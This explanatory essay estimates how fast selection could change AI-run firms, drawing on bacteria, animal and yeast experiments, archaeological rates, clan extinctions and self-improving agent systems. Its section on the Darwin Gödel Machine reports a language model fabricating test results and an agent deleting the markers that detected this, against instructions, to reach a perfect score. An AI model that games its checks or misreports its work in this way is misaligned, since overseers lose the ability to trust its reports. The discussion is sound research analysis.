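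The genetic evidence supports this. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The decisive mutation placed a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present, and further copies strengthened the ability to use citrate. At least two earlier mutations had made this step more likely.

Selection couldn't have favored those earlier mutations for their role in citrate use, because citrate use didn't exist yet. They must have spread because they helped in some other way, or by luck. In Arthur's combination lock, by contrast, every correct letter stays in place as soon as it appears. Blount concludes that gradual, cumulative selection does not easily produce abilities that depend on such preparation. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues later concluded, in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent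 on maintaining adaptive potential* (2018), that the population also had to remain capable of evolving citrate use until competition eased.

Other biologists think citrate use took 31,000 generations to evolve because of the strain Lenski chose. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde argue that this strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12, another common laboratory strain. If they are right, the long wait is weak evidence of how hard citrate use is to evolve in general.

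In either case, this is one event in twelve populations over tens of thousands of generations, so it can't support a general estimate of how long new abilities take to evolve. The starting point would matter for AI-run firms too. If a firm's AI model can already write a misleading advertisement, that skill doesn't have to evolve through selection.

### From bacteria to firms

At one round of selection a month, 500 generations of AI-run firms would take 42 years, and 31,000 would take almost 2,600 years. Even at one round a day, a five-year transition would contain about 1,800 rounds, fewer than the bacteria's first 2,000 generations.

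Firms would also try far fewer variants than the bacteria did. Lenski estimates in lecture slides that each population had had billions of mutations by generation 67,000, about 10,000 days into the experiment. Even at two billion, that is 200,000 new mutations per flask per day. If 1,000 firms each produced one copy a month, each with one new change, they would try 60,000 changes in five years, about as many as arise in one flask in seven hours.

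Changes to firms would be much better on average than mutations, because people or AI agents would design them, while mutations are random and mostly don't help. To match the number of useful changes in one flask over five years, each change to a firm would have to be about 6,000 times as likely to help as a mutation. This may be possible, and a somewhat lower figure may be enough. Lenski notes that the supply of mutations doesn't limit the speed of adaptation in populations this large, since many good mutations lose out to others that arise at the same time. Nobody has measured how often changes to AI-run firms are useful, so the comparison can't yet show how fast firms would adapt.

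Selection can also act on smaller advantages in larger populations. Among 1,000 firms, chance would outweigh most advantages smaller than about 0.1% per round, but among 5 million cells, much smaller advantages can still affect the outcome.

Selection among bacteria needs no separate evaluation time, because a bacterium's result is the number of copies it leaves. The same is true in experiments with digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs. Owners of firms, however, have to wait for results from the market.

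Lenski also kept the environment as simple as possible. He used a solution with little sugar, partly to keep the bacteria from building up waste products that other types could feed on, which would make a type's success depend on how common it was. Even so, several types often coexisted in one flask for long periods. Markets are much less controlled, since each successful firm changes the prices and customers that other firms face. Firms can also copy parts of one another's designs, which these bacteria cannot do because they don't exchange genes.

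Selection experiments with animals usually start from populations with plenty of inherited differences. Lenski explains that researchers choose such populations because they would otherwise see no response in the time available. These experiments therefore test how quickly selection can change the frequency of existing traits. A population of AI-run firms would also start with differences for selection to act on if their owners had given them different instructions.

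### Beetles in groups

A firm's results depend on how its members work together, so experiments that select whole groups match firms more closely than experiments that select single cells. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade kept many small groups of flour beetles. In one line he favored the groups with the most beetles as the source of new groups, and in another he favored those with the fewest.

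After nine rounds, groups in the first line averaged 178 beetles and groups in the second averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. If the lines started out equal, the ratio between them grew by about 27% per round. Wade selected the lines in opposite directions, so each changed by less than the ninefold difference between them.

Wade also tested selection on individual beetles, which had no effect on group size. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock* reports this comparison and notes that selection among groups could either raise or lower group size, even though Wade had formed the groups at random. The size of a beetle group depends partly on how its members treat one another. For example, a beetle that eats other beetles' eggs gets a meal but leaves the group smaller.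 Unlike choosing beetles by their own success, choosing groups by size takes that harm into account.

Similar results have come from plants and from mixtures of species. Leaf area in thale cress responded to selection among groups but not among individual plants. Swenson and colleagues selected whole samples of soil and produced soils that supported more plant growth. Selecting soil samples is perhaps the nearest biological equivalent to copying a business with many different parts, because a sample has no single set of genes and its behavior depends on many kinds of organism.

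### Hens that stopped killing one another

Laying hens that share a cage often peck one another to death. In an experiment published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir housed nine daughters of the same father in each cage. He kept or rejected whole families based on how long the hens in the cage lived and how many eggs they laid in total. According to the livestock review, the death rate fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6.

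The comparison hens were unselected and lived alone, with no cage-mates to attack them. By generation 6, the selected hens died at about the same rate in groups of nine as these hens did alone. This suggests that selection had removed most of the deaths that hens caused one another. Selection may not have caused the entire fall in deaths, though, because other conditions in the group cages might also have changed between the two generations. An unselected line in the same kind of cage would have been a stronger control.

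The size of the effect is still plausible. If each hen's risk of dying depends on many small influences whose combined effect follows a bell curve, the fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8% is a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. That is 0.46 per generation over four generations, close to the 0.42 that the breeder's equation gave for firms with a heritability of 0.3 when owners copied the best fifth.

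An experiment with Japanese quail compared two selection rules more directly. The birds had limited access to food, so a bird could gain weight by leaving less for its cage-mates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits* describes how researchers selected one line only for genes that raised a bird's own weight. In the other line, they also counted the effect of a bird's genes on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds, the second line had gained about 0.52 grams per round, give or take 0.25. The first line had gained no weight, and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 per round.

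Those 23 rounds covered only six generations, because the researchers selected from overlapping batches of chicks. The owner of many AI-run firms could likewise select every month even if the average firm was four months old when the owner copied it. Counting each monthly decision as a generation would then overstate the number of generations fourfold.

### Yeast that forms clusters

Yeast usually lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew it under conditions that should favor larger bodies, to find out how quickly the first steps toward many-celled life could happen. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so once a day the researchers let the yeast settle in a tube, kept what had reached the bottom and threw away the rest.

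Clusters of yeast cells can appear within seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. They form when a mutation disables a single gene, *ACE2*, so that new cells stay attached to their parents in a branching shape like a snowflake. Large clusters break apart under their own strain, and the pieces grow into new clusters. Each piece traces back to one cell, so its cells are nearly always genetically identical. A mutation that changes a cluster's shape therefore passes to the whole next cluster, and the cells within it have little opportunity to compete with one another.

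*Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* compared six populations of baker's yeast selected daily for fast settling with six unselected controls. Clusters appeared under selection on day 19 of the 19-day experiment and never appeared without it. In another species of yeast, all six selected populations had clusters within 7 days, although clusters occasionally appeared without selection too. In a separate study of that species, *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, researchers let the yeast settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of the liquid. All ten populations had clusters by the tenth round of this selection.

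Making the clusters much larger took longer. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes five populations that went through 600 daily rounds of selection. They began as snowflake yeast because the researchers had already removed *ACE2*. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that their clusters grew up to 20,000-fold, an average of only 1.7% per round.

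The same paper shows that a group's response to selection doesn't depend only on how faithfully whole groups are copied. It compared snowflake yeast with yeast whose cells live separately and clump together as they sink. Over 24 weeks, the clumping yeast came to settle 12 times faster than at the start, and the snowflake yeast only 1.3 times faster. This is possibly because individual cells inherit the ability to stick to other cells, so selection could improve the clumps even though no clump was a copy of an earlier one. Selection among AI-run firms could similarly spread a type of agent that makes firms successful, even if owners assembled every new team from scratch.

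### Existing traits and new abilities

The table compares these results and shows how long the rounds would take at one round a month.

| Experiment | Change | Rounds | Time at one round a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir's hens | Deaths fell from 68% to 8.8% | 4 | 4 months |
| Wade's beetles | 178 beetles per group in one line, 20 in the other | 9 | 9 months |
| Yeast, first clusters | Single cells began to form clusters | 7 to 19 | 7 to 19 months |
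| *E. coli*, early gain | Fitness rose by 13% | 500 | 42 years |
| Yeast, larger clusters | Size increased up to 20,000-fold | 600 | 50 years |
| *E. coli*, citrate use | A new food source in one population of twelve | About 31,000 | About 2,600 years |

(A round is one cell generation for the bacteria, one generation for the hens, and one selection of groups for the beetles and yeast. A daily round of yeast selection contains several cell generations.)

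The hens and beetles changed quickly because they already differed in heritable ways, and strong selection made some of those differences more common. A population of AI-run firms could change just as quickly in how aggressively they sell, for example, if the firms differed in this from the start and their copies inherited the difference.

New traits can also evolve quickly, however. The yeast in the controlled experiment started without inherited differences and still formed clusters in less than three weeks. Disabling one gene was enough, the change helped at once, and it could happen in any of an enormous number of cells. Citrate use required several changes, and the early ones didn't let the bacteria use citrate. How quickly a trait evolves seems to depend more on how many changes it needs, and whether each is useful by itself, than on whether the trait is new.

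Losing a restraint, like the shut-off circuit in the example of self-copying machines, is often a single step with an immediate benefit, so it is more like the evolution of the first yeast clusters than that of citrate use. A complicated scheme whose parts are useless on their own would be much harder for blind selection to find, although an AI agent might design the whole scheme at once.

### When nobody runs the experiment

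In the beetle, hen, quail and yeast experiments, researchers chose one or two traits to select for, applied the same rule every round, and replaced the losers with descendants of the winners. Markets select far less consistently. A firm's profit depends on many traits and on luck, unprofitable firms can survive for years on savings or loans, and what customers want can change between rounds.

Selection in a market would therefore usually change a given trait more slowly. If the correlation between the trait and success is 0.1, the response is about a tenth of what an experimenter would get by selecting for the trait directly. At that rate, a shift as large as the one in Muir's hens would take about 40 generations instead of four. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* similarly stresses that daily settling in the yeast experiments is a tool for selecting on size and doesn't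 reproduce any particular situation in nature.

Many biologists doubt that selection among whole groups has much effect unless an experimenter does the selecting. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few individuals move between groups, and failed groups disappear without survivors joining new ones. These conditions seem rare in nature. Human firms also meet them poorly, since employees change jobs and the staff of a bankrupt company take their habits to their next employers.

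AI-run firms could come closer to the conditions of these experiments. An owner could fill a firm with copies of the same agent, keep them from working anywhere else, and delete them all when the firm closed. Such firms would be well suited to selection among groups, even if no one intended an experiment. They would resemble the experiments less if owners reused agents or their records from failed firms in new ones.

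An owner with hundreds of firms could also take the experimenter's place by ranking them every month and copying the best. Selection might then work about as fast as in the experiments, but its effects would depend heavily on what the owner ranked. Ranking individual agents by their own sales could repeat the quail result. Agents that take the easiest customers from their colleagues could spread while the firms earn no more. Ranking whole firms would discourage this, because the damage would reduce the firm's total, but it would give firms no reason to avoid harming outsiders. Muir's rule protected hens from their cage-mates because each death lowered the cage's score, and a firm's profit doesn't fall in the same way when it harms people outside the firm.

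## Measured rates of cultural change

Archaeologists have measured how the sizes of pots, weapons and houses changed over centuries without experimental intervention. People learn to make these things through teaching and imitation, and firms pass on many of their methods the same way. So these measurements can give a rough idea of how fast firms might change on their own, but only if the comparison uses the same unit and similar lengths of time.

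### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane, who later worked out the cost of changing many traits at once, proposed a unit for rates of evolution in 1949. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂ ÷ x₁) ÷ time in millions of years

Here x₁ and x₂ are a trait's average values at the start and the end. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or 4% per million years.

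Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, applies such measures to human height. Gingerich's own generation averages 170.7 centimeters and the next one 171.6, a difference of about 0.005 in natural logarithms. If the generations are 25 years (0.000025 million years) apart, the rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.000025, or 200 darwins, which is 5,000 times Haldane's figure for horses.

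Haldane also noted that if evolution depends on selection, it makes more sense to count time in generations and to compare the change with the variation already present in the population. Gingerich named the resulting unit the haldane:

rate in haldanes = (difference between averages ÷ standard deviation) ÷ number of generations

The averages and the standard deviation come from the logarithms of the measurements. In the height example, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.05, or 0.1 haldanes. With a heritability of 0.5, selection could have produced this change if taller people had enough extra children to give a selection differential of 0.2 standard deviations. Gingerich doesn't claim this happened, since better food could also explain it. Both units measure only how much a trait changed, whether the cause was selection, learning or chance.

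For comparison, Muir's hens changed at about 0.46 haldanes over four generations. The geneticist D. S. Falconer bred mice for 23 generations, some lines for large bodies and others for small ones. Gingerich calculated that these lines changed at 0.11 and 0.14 haldanes on average.

### Why short measurements look fast

Rates of evolution fall as the interval between measurements gets longer. Gingerich shows why with three simulated populations that all move 0.1 standard deviations every generation and differ only in the direction they move.

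| Direction of change | Typical net change over 100 generations | Rate over 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10 standard deviations | 0.1 haldanes |
| Random each generation | About 1 | About 0.01 |
| Reverses each generation | At most 0.1 | At most 0.001 |

A measurement over one generation would give 0.1 haldanes for all three. On a graph of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval, steady change gives a flat line, random change a slope of −0.5, and constant reversal a slope of −1. A slope of −1 means that measuring over ten times as many generations gives a tenth of the rate.

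Real populations mostly resemble the one that keeps reversing. The slopes in Gingerich's collection were −1.05 for changes within historical times and −1.02 for fossils. Rates were typically 0.01 to 0.1 haldanes over 10 to 100 generations, and as low as a millionth of a haldane over a million generations. By extending the lines back to a single generation, Gingerich estimated changes of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more for both kinds of data. Falconer's selected mice had much flatter slopes, of −0.24 and −0.15, because he kept selecting them in one direction.

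The reversals occur partly because there are limits on what bodies can do. The largest and smallest living mammals differ by about 100 standard deviations in the logarithm of body weight. Gingerich calculates that random steps of 0.1 standard deviations could have filled that range in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time available. *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) supports the pattern over moderate intervals, reporting that fossil changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Over longer periods, the slope moves toward −0.5.

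### Tools and animal bodies

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested the common belief that culture changes faster than bodies do. Perreault collected 573 rates of change from archaeological work on objects such as stone points, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and longhouses. Each rate described a single measurement, such as the length of a point or the thickness of a pot's wall. Perreault compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory populations and populations that people had disturbed.

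The cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the biological ones 3,187, but these averages combine rates measured over very different time intervals. To compare the two groups over equal intervals, Perreault fitted a line to each on a graph of log rate against log interval, using a model that accounted for some studies supplying many more rates than others. The slope was −0.60 for technologies and −0.79 for animals.

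| Interval | Typical change in a technology | Typical change in an animal trait |
|---|---|---|
| About six weeks | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Technologies changed 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year and 5.7 times as fast over a thousand years. The gap grows with time because technologies retain more of their changes. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation and leaving out fossils, culture changed faster over every interval.

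The true difference could be larger or smaller. When objects at a site change suddenly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants adopted a new style or other people moved in, so the data probably miss some of the fastest cultural changes. Animals can also change shape within a lifetime in response to food or weather, so some of the fast biological rates may reflect this instead of evolution.

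Perreault also doubts how far the result extends to social norms and institutions, which resemble a firm's routines more than arrowhead widths do. Even complex technologies can stay the same for centuries. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

### Comparing a week with a century

A typical object on Perreault's line for technologies would change by about 0.5% in a week and 15% in a century. In darwins, the weekly rate is about 170 times the rate over the century, although both describe the same process. An observer who compared a week of AI-run firms with a century of human ones could therefore find that the AI-run firms changed about 170 times faster, even if both followed Perreault's line. The factor would be about 5,200 with Gingerich's slope of −1. These figures are approximate, because few of the measurements cover periods as short as a week.

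For example, if AI-run firms took 10% longer to pay refunds this month than last month, the rate would be 1.14 million darwins, nearly twice the fastest of Perreault's 573 cultural rates. If refund times returned to their original level the next month, the rate over two months would be zero. Random variation in a small sample of firms could also produce a high one-month rate, even if AI-run firms as a whole had not changed.

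A fairer test would compare changes over equal periods. Perreault's line gives a typical change of 0.8% in a month and 4% in five years, so a 10% change in a month would still be unusually large. A change that continued in the same direction for a year would be much better evidence of rapid change than a change in any single month.

Averages over long periods can also hide bursts of rapid change. Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, analyzed the harmony and sound of about 17,000 recordings from the US charts between 1960 and 2010. The music changed throughout the period but much faster at some times than at others. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) found a similar pattern in a database of past societies, where rapid changes interrupted periods of apparent stability. So a slow average over a century doesn't prove that human institutions could never change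 quickly.

The human baseline may also be rising. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching first place rose from about a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades, so an album's average time at the top fell from about a month to nine days. These figures measure turnover, not whether newer albums improved on older ones.

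### Clans in the New Guinea highlands

The closest precedent for counting rounds of selection among organizations is a study of tribal warfare. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' accounts of the New Guinea highlands before colonial contact to examine whether groups died out often enough for competition among them to spread a custom that helped the whole group.

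In *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*, Richerson and Boyd (1997) summarize results from five New Guinea populations with usable records, where between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups died out per generation. After allowing for the quality of the data, they put the long-run rate for the area at 10% to 20%. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives a median of 16.7%, and a rate of 18% per 25-year generation for the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented cases. A clan usually died out because it lost a war and most of its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans.

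The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- New groups form when old ones split. A new group made up of migrants from many places would mix their customs and erase the differences between groups. The records strongly support this assumption, since new groups always came from existing ones, usually large and successful ones.
- Groups stay different even though people move between them. In the theory, this happens because newcomers tend to adopt whatever most people around them do.
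- The differences affect which groups survive. Here the New Guinea evidence is weak. Groups clearly had different customs, but there was little sign that the differences lasted for long or directly caused extinctions.

Under these assumptions, a favored institution that starts out rare becomes common in about a thousand years, or 40 generations of 25 years. Richerson and Boyd find this roughly consistent with evidence from western North America, where major displacements of one people by another happened on a similar timescale.

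The spread formula gives a similar answer. If 16.7% of clans without a custom die out each generation, clans with it never do, and surviving clans split to replace those lost, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by 20% per generation. The custom then takes 37 generations, or about 930 years, to spread from 1% of clans to 90%. It takes about 760 years if the extinction rate is 20%, and about 1,600 years if it is 10%. If the custom only halves the risk of extinction, from 16.7% to 8.35%, the spread takes about 1,800 years.

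At one round a month, 40 rounds would take AI-run firms three years and four months, which fits within a five-year transition. But to match the growth advantage in this calculation, 16.7% of the firms without the favored practice would have to close every month, or 89% within a year, and copies of the surviving firms would have to replace them. If fewer firms closed, the practice would need more rounds to spread.

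### Disputes about the estimate

Later authors disagree on the extinction rate. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same work for a rate of 10% every 25 years, the bottom of the long-run range.

Turchin accepts the high rates for clans but argues that clans are the wrong unit for explaining how large societies evolve. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced one another. Most wars were between clans of the same people, so they couldn't spread or eliminate customs that all these clans shared. On the open steppes of Eurasia, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometers.

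The same problem could arise with AI-run firms. If one owner gives every branch the same sales instructions and closes the weakest branches each month, turnover is high, but selection can't change those instructions unless the branches compete with others that use different ones.

Other researchers doubt that selection among groups explains much of human cooperation. Ross and Atkinson (2016) argue that gradual cultural change with distance can look like sharp differences between groups, which would leave less for selection among groups to act on. Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham (2016) propose that self-interested people create rules by bargaining and coercion, in which case useful institutions could appear without any group dying out. These objections concern how often selection among groups happens, so the estimate of its speed could still be right where the assumptions hold.

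Frequent extinction may slow cultural progress. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* presents a model in which high rates of extinction among small local groups reduce cultural diversity and slow cumulative change, much as very accurate copying does. The model follows traits that neither help nor harm their groups, so it doesn't show what happens to a custom that selection strongly favors. Still, it suggests that closing firms faster could destroy new ideas before anyone has built on them.

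### Imitation instead of replacement

A clan can adopt a neighbor's custom in place of its own without a war. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes the replacement of groups from two other ways useful customs spread. People copy the customs of successful groups, and they move to successful groups. Both processes can favor some customs over others without waiting for a group to die out.

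Even occasional imitation spreads a custom much faster than replacement does. If each clan compares its custom with one other clan's every ten years, on average, and adopts the other custom when it is better, the better custom spreads from 1% of clans to 90% in 68 years, compared with 930 years by replacement. Imitation would be slower than replacement only if clans made this comparison less than once every 137 years.

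Perreault gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than bodies. First, people can change customs on purpose. A toolmaker who improves a design can teach it at once, whereas genetic evolution has to wait for a useful mutation. Second, people learn from contemporaries as well as from parents, so an idea can spread like an epidemic within a single human generation. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) add that evolutionary models can include deliberate changes and very short cultural generations, such as those in semiconductor technology.

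Yet Richerson and colleagues also write that institutions changed almost imperceptibly through most of history. Societies with the same environment and tools often kept quite different institutions. One explanation is that a person can adopt a better knife alone, but can't adopt a new marriage rule or way of settling disputes unless others do too. Groups may also punish people who break with custom.

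Some practices are hard to imitate because outsiders can't see them. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* discusses gangs of lobster fishers who defend shared fishing grounds. A gang can see the antennas on a neighboring gang's boats and infer that its members use radios, but it can't see a good bookkeeping system. Such a system might never spread by imitation, but it could still become common if gangs without it tended to fail and gangs with it grew or split.

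### Firms that improve without closing

When firms copy one another's practices, the number of firm generations no longer limits how fast a practice can spread. The speed depends on the time between one firm adopting a practice and another copying it. The table compares how long a better practice would take to spread from 1% of groups to 90%.

| How the practice spreads | Assumed pace | Time |
|---|---|---|
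| Replacement of clans | 16.7% of clans without it die out every 25 years | 930 years |
| Replacement of workplaces | 12.9% of workplaces without it close every year | 49 years |
| Imitation among firms | Each firm examines one other firm a year | 7 years |
| Imitation among firms | Each firm examines one other firm a month | 7 months |

(In the replacement rows, groups with the practice never close and copies of the survivors fill every gap. In the imitation rows, a firm always recognizes and adopts a better practice when it examines one.)

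The last two rows give optimistic estimates, because a firm may see that a rival is doing well without knowing which practice is responsible. If only one in ten monthly examinations led a firm to adopt the better practice, the practice would take almost six years to spread instead of seven months. Evaluation time therefore limits imitation as well as replacement.

AI-run firms would lack some of the obstacles that slow institutional change among people. An owner can give every agent a new procedure in a minute by changing their shared instructions, and no agent has to wait for the others to agree. The firm could also test and revise the procedure before anyone else copied it, as in the formal models of inherited learning. Firms could plausibly change the practices that outsiders can see, such as prices, advertisements and refund terms, much faster than New Guinea clans or the pots in Perreault's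 data changed.

Imitation can also spread practices that don't help the firms that adopt them. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* points out that social learning can spread a trait regardless of its effect on the people who carry it, much as a virus spreads. Owners might copy a fashionable sales technique from a famous firm even if it did nothing for that firm's profit.

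Owners might also copy only part of what makes a firm work. Santana and colleagues (2016) note that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits. A firm might take a rival's aggressive advertising but leave out the generous refunds that kept customers from complaining. Selective copying could also do good, since owners could adopt a firm's accounting system without its habit of misleading customers.

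Hidden practices would spread more slowly among competitors. A private instruction to mislead customers is hidden, like the lobster gang's bookkeeping system. Unless it leaked, it would spread mainly as firms that used it grew and others closed, so the generation time of firms would set the pace.

Imitation and replacement can also interfere with each other. Once most firms have copied a successful practice, closures can do little to make it more common. Official counts of openings and closures might stay level while almost every firm changed how it treated its customers. People would have to watch what existing firms do to notice such a change.

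## Experiments with evolving software and AI agents

Copying a program costs almost nothing and introduces no errors, so experiments with evolving software can show what limits selection when copying does not. In the latest experiments, AI agents rewrite their own code, and a complete round takes hours. Testing new versions usually costs more than writing them.

### Programs that copy themselves

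In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray started a system called Tierra with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants filled the computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray deliberately made the copying imperfect. Over thousands of generations, shorter programs spread because they finished copying sooner. Some were parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost their own copying code and used a neighbor's. Ray set no test except survival, so selection favored programs that left more copies.

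Avida, a later system of the same kind, lets experimenters reward programs with extra processor time for doing logical operations. In 2003, Richard Lenski, who also ran the bacteria experiment, and three colleagues used it to study how complex functions evolve. They ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs for roughly 15,000 generations each. The hardest operation, which checks whether two numbers match digit by digit, requires a program to combine at least five simpler steps. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only this operation, it evolved in none of another 50 populations. The number of rounds needed therefore depended heavily on whether the intermediate steps were rewarded.

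### Agents that rewrite their own code

Changes in Tierra and Avida were random. In newer systems a language model writes them, which makes useful changes far more common. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that starts with one programming agent and repeats five steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
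2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests and proposes an improvement, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent writes this change into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

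The main run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. In a second run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the underlying language models never changed, so all the improvement came from the code around them.

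The improvements also carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, the original code solved 19% of 200 tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. An AI-run firm might likewise keep much of its improvement from selection when its owner switched to a newer model.

The archive mattered because the line leading to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent. An owner who copied only improvements would have ended that line. In a comparison run without an archive, each new agent built on the latest working version, and a bad change made later progress harder. In another comparison run, the original agent wrote every change, and the gains soon tapered off.

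With two agents in progress at a time, each took about eight hours. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of this time went to writing and how much to testing, but their cost estimates suggest that testing took much more. One 60-task test cost about $350, or $6 per task. Writing a new version is also a single programming task, so if it cost about as much as one test task, a full test cost about 60 times as much as writing the version it tested.

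### The deleted markers

In a separate run of 150 iterations, the researchers tried to fix one fault: the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests, and invented the results, when it had run nothing. To detect this, they made the agent's code add markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool report.

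One descendant, agent 114, reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. Agent 96 had made some real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have kept agent 114 instead.

Two generations were enough because the change was a simple deletion that raised the score immediately. This happened although the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found such tricks more common when it was visible. An AI-run firm that kept its own accounts would have a similar opportunity, since changing how it recorded its results could be easier than improving them.

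### AlphaEvolve and the cost of a good test

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that solve a given problem, not the agents that write them. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only top-ranked programs that work correctly return to the population, and the system preserves some variety among them. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses from scheduling work in data centers to designing circuits.

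How long a round takes depends on the evaluator, since some programs can be scored almost immediately and others must run for a long time first. Deciding what to test can take much longer than the testing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A count of the system's rounds would leave out this human work.

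### Ninety-nine rewrites, seven improvements

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, evolves agents that do AI research, such as improving the code that trains a model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run in which an outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code. Each rewritten agent worked on the same tasks with the same budget. The system adopted a rewrite only if it beat the best score so far on data that the agent being tested never saw.

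Seven rewrites passed, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs adopted only two and four rewrites. In the main run, the system tried a new version about every two hours but replaced the old one only every 27 hours on average. Cumulative adaptation depends on the time between replacements. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it.

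For 1,000 firms to match the useful changes in one of Lenski's flasks, each change to a firm would have to be about 6,000 times as likely to help as a mutation. AIDE² adopted one in every 14 rewrites. On the same estimate of their mutation rate, the bacteria went through about 16 million mutations for each one that took over a flask in the early years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many helpful mutations lose out to better ones before they can take over, but a factor of 6,000 still looks attainable for changes to software. Changes to prices or suppliers may succeed much less often.

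Later rounds achieved less outside the tasks used for selection. Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents adopted at steps 47 and 85 on four other sets of tasks. Both beat the starting agent on all four, but the step-85 agent clearly beat the step-47 agent on only one. Noisy grading is part of the problem. If a worse agent gets a lucky grade and becomes the new standard, every later rewrite starts from it.

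The researchers also tested whether improved agents could speed up the process. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of proposing rewrites and compared it with the human-engineered agent, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent reached its final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion, so there is no firm evidence yet that each round of this process makes the next one faster.

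The agents got better at writing code that worked well in real programs, though no one selected for this. On separate tasks, they wrote code meant to speed up a calculation. In 55% of 38 cases, the starting agent's code passed a speed test but crashed or lost most of its advantage inside a real program. By step 85 the rate had fallen to 32%. Hidden grading may be one reason, because an agent that tuned its work to the visible score would do worse on data it couldn't see. An owner could similarly judge firms by results their agents don't see, such as how many customers come back after a year.

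### Evolving a team

AI-run firms would usually contain several agents working together, and a third system evolves this kind of teamwork directly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with one language model and have copies of it work as a team. A written workflow specifies each copy's role, its instructions, what it must hand over, and the order of work.

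In each cycle, the model proposes a workflow for a research task, carries it out, and compares the result with its best so far. After about ten attempts per task, it runs the best workflow 18 times and ranks the results. The researchers then train the model on the 15 best runs, and the trained model begins the next cycle.

Training passes on the team's acquired habits. When given no workflow, the original model delegated work to another copy in 1 of 110 runs, its first successor in 48, and its second in 87. An owner could use the same method to give a new firm an old firm's working habits, even if nobody had written them down.

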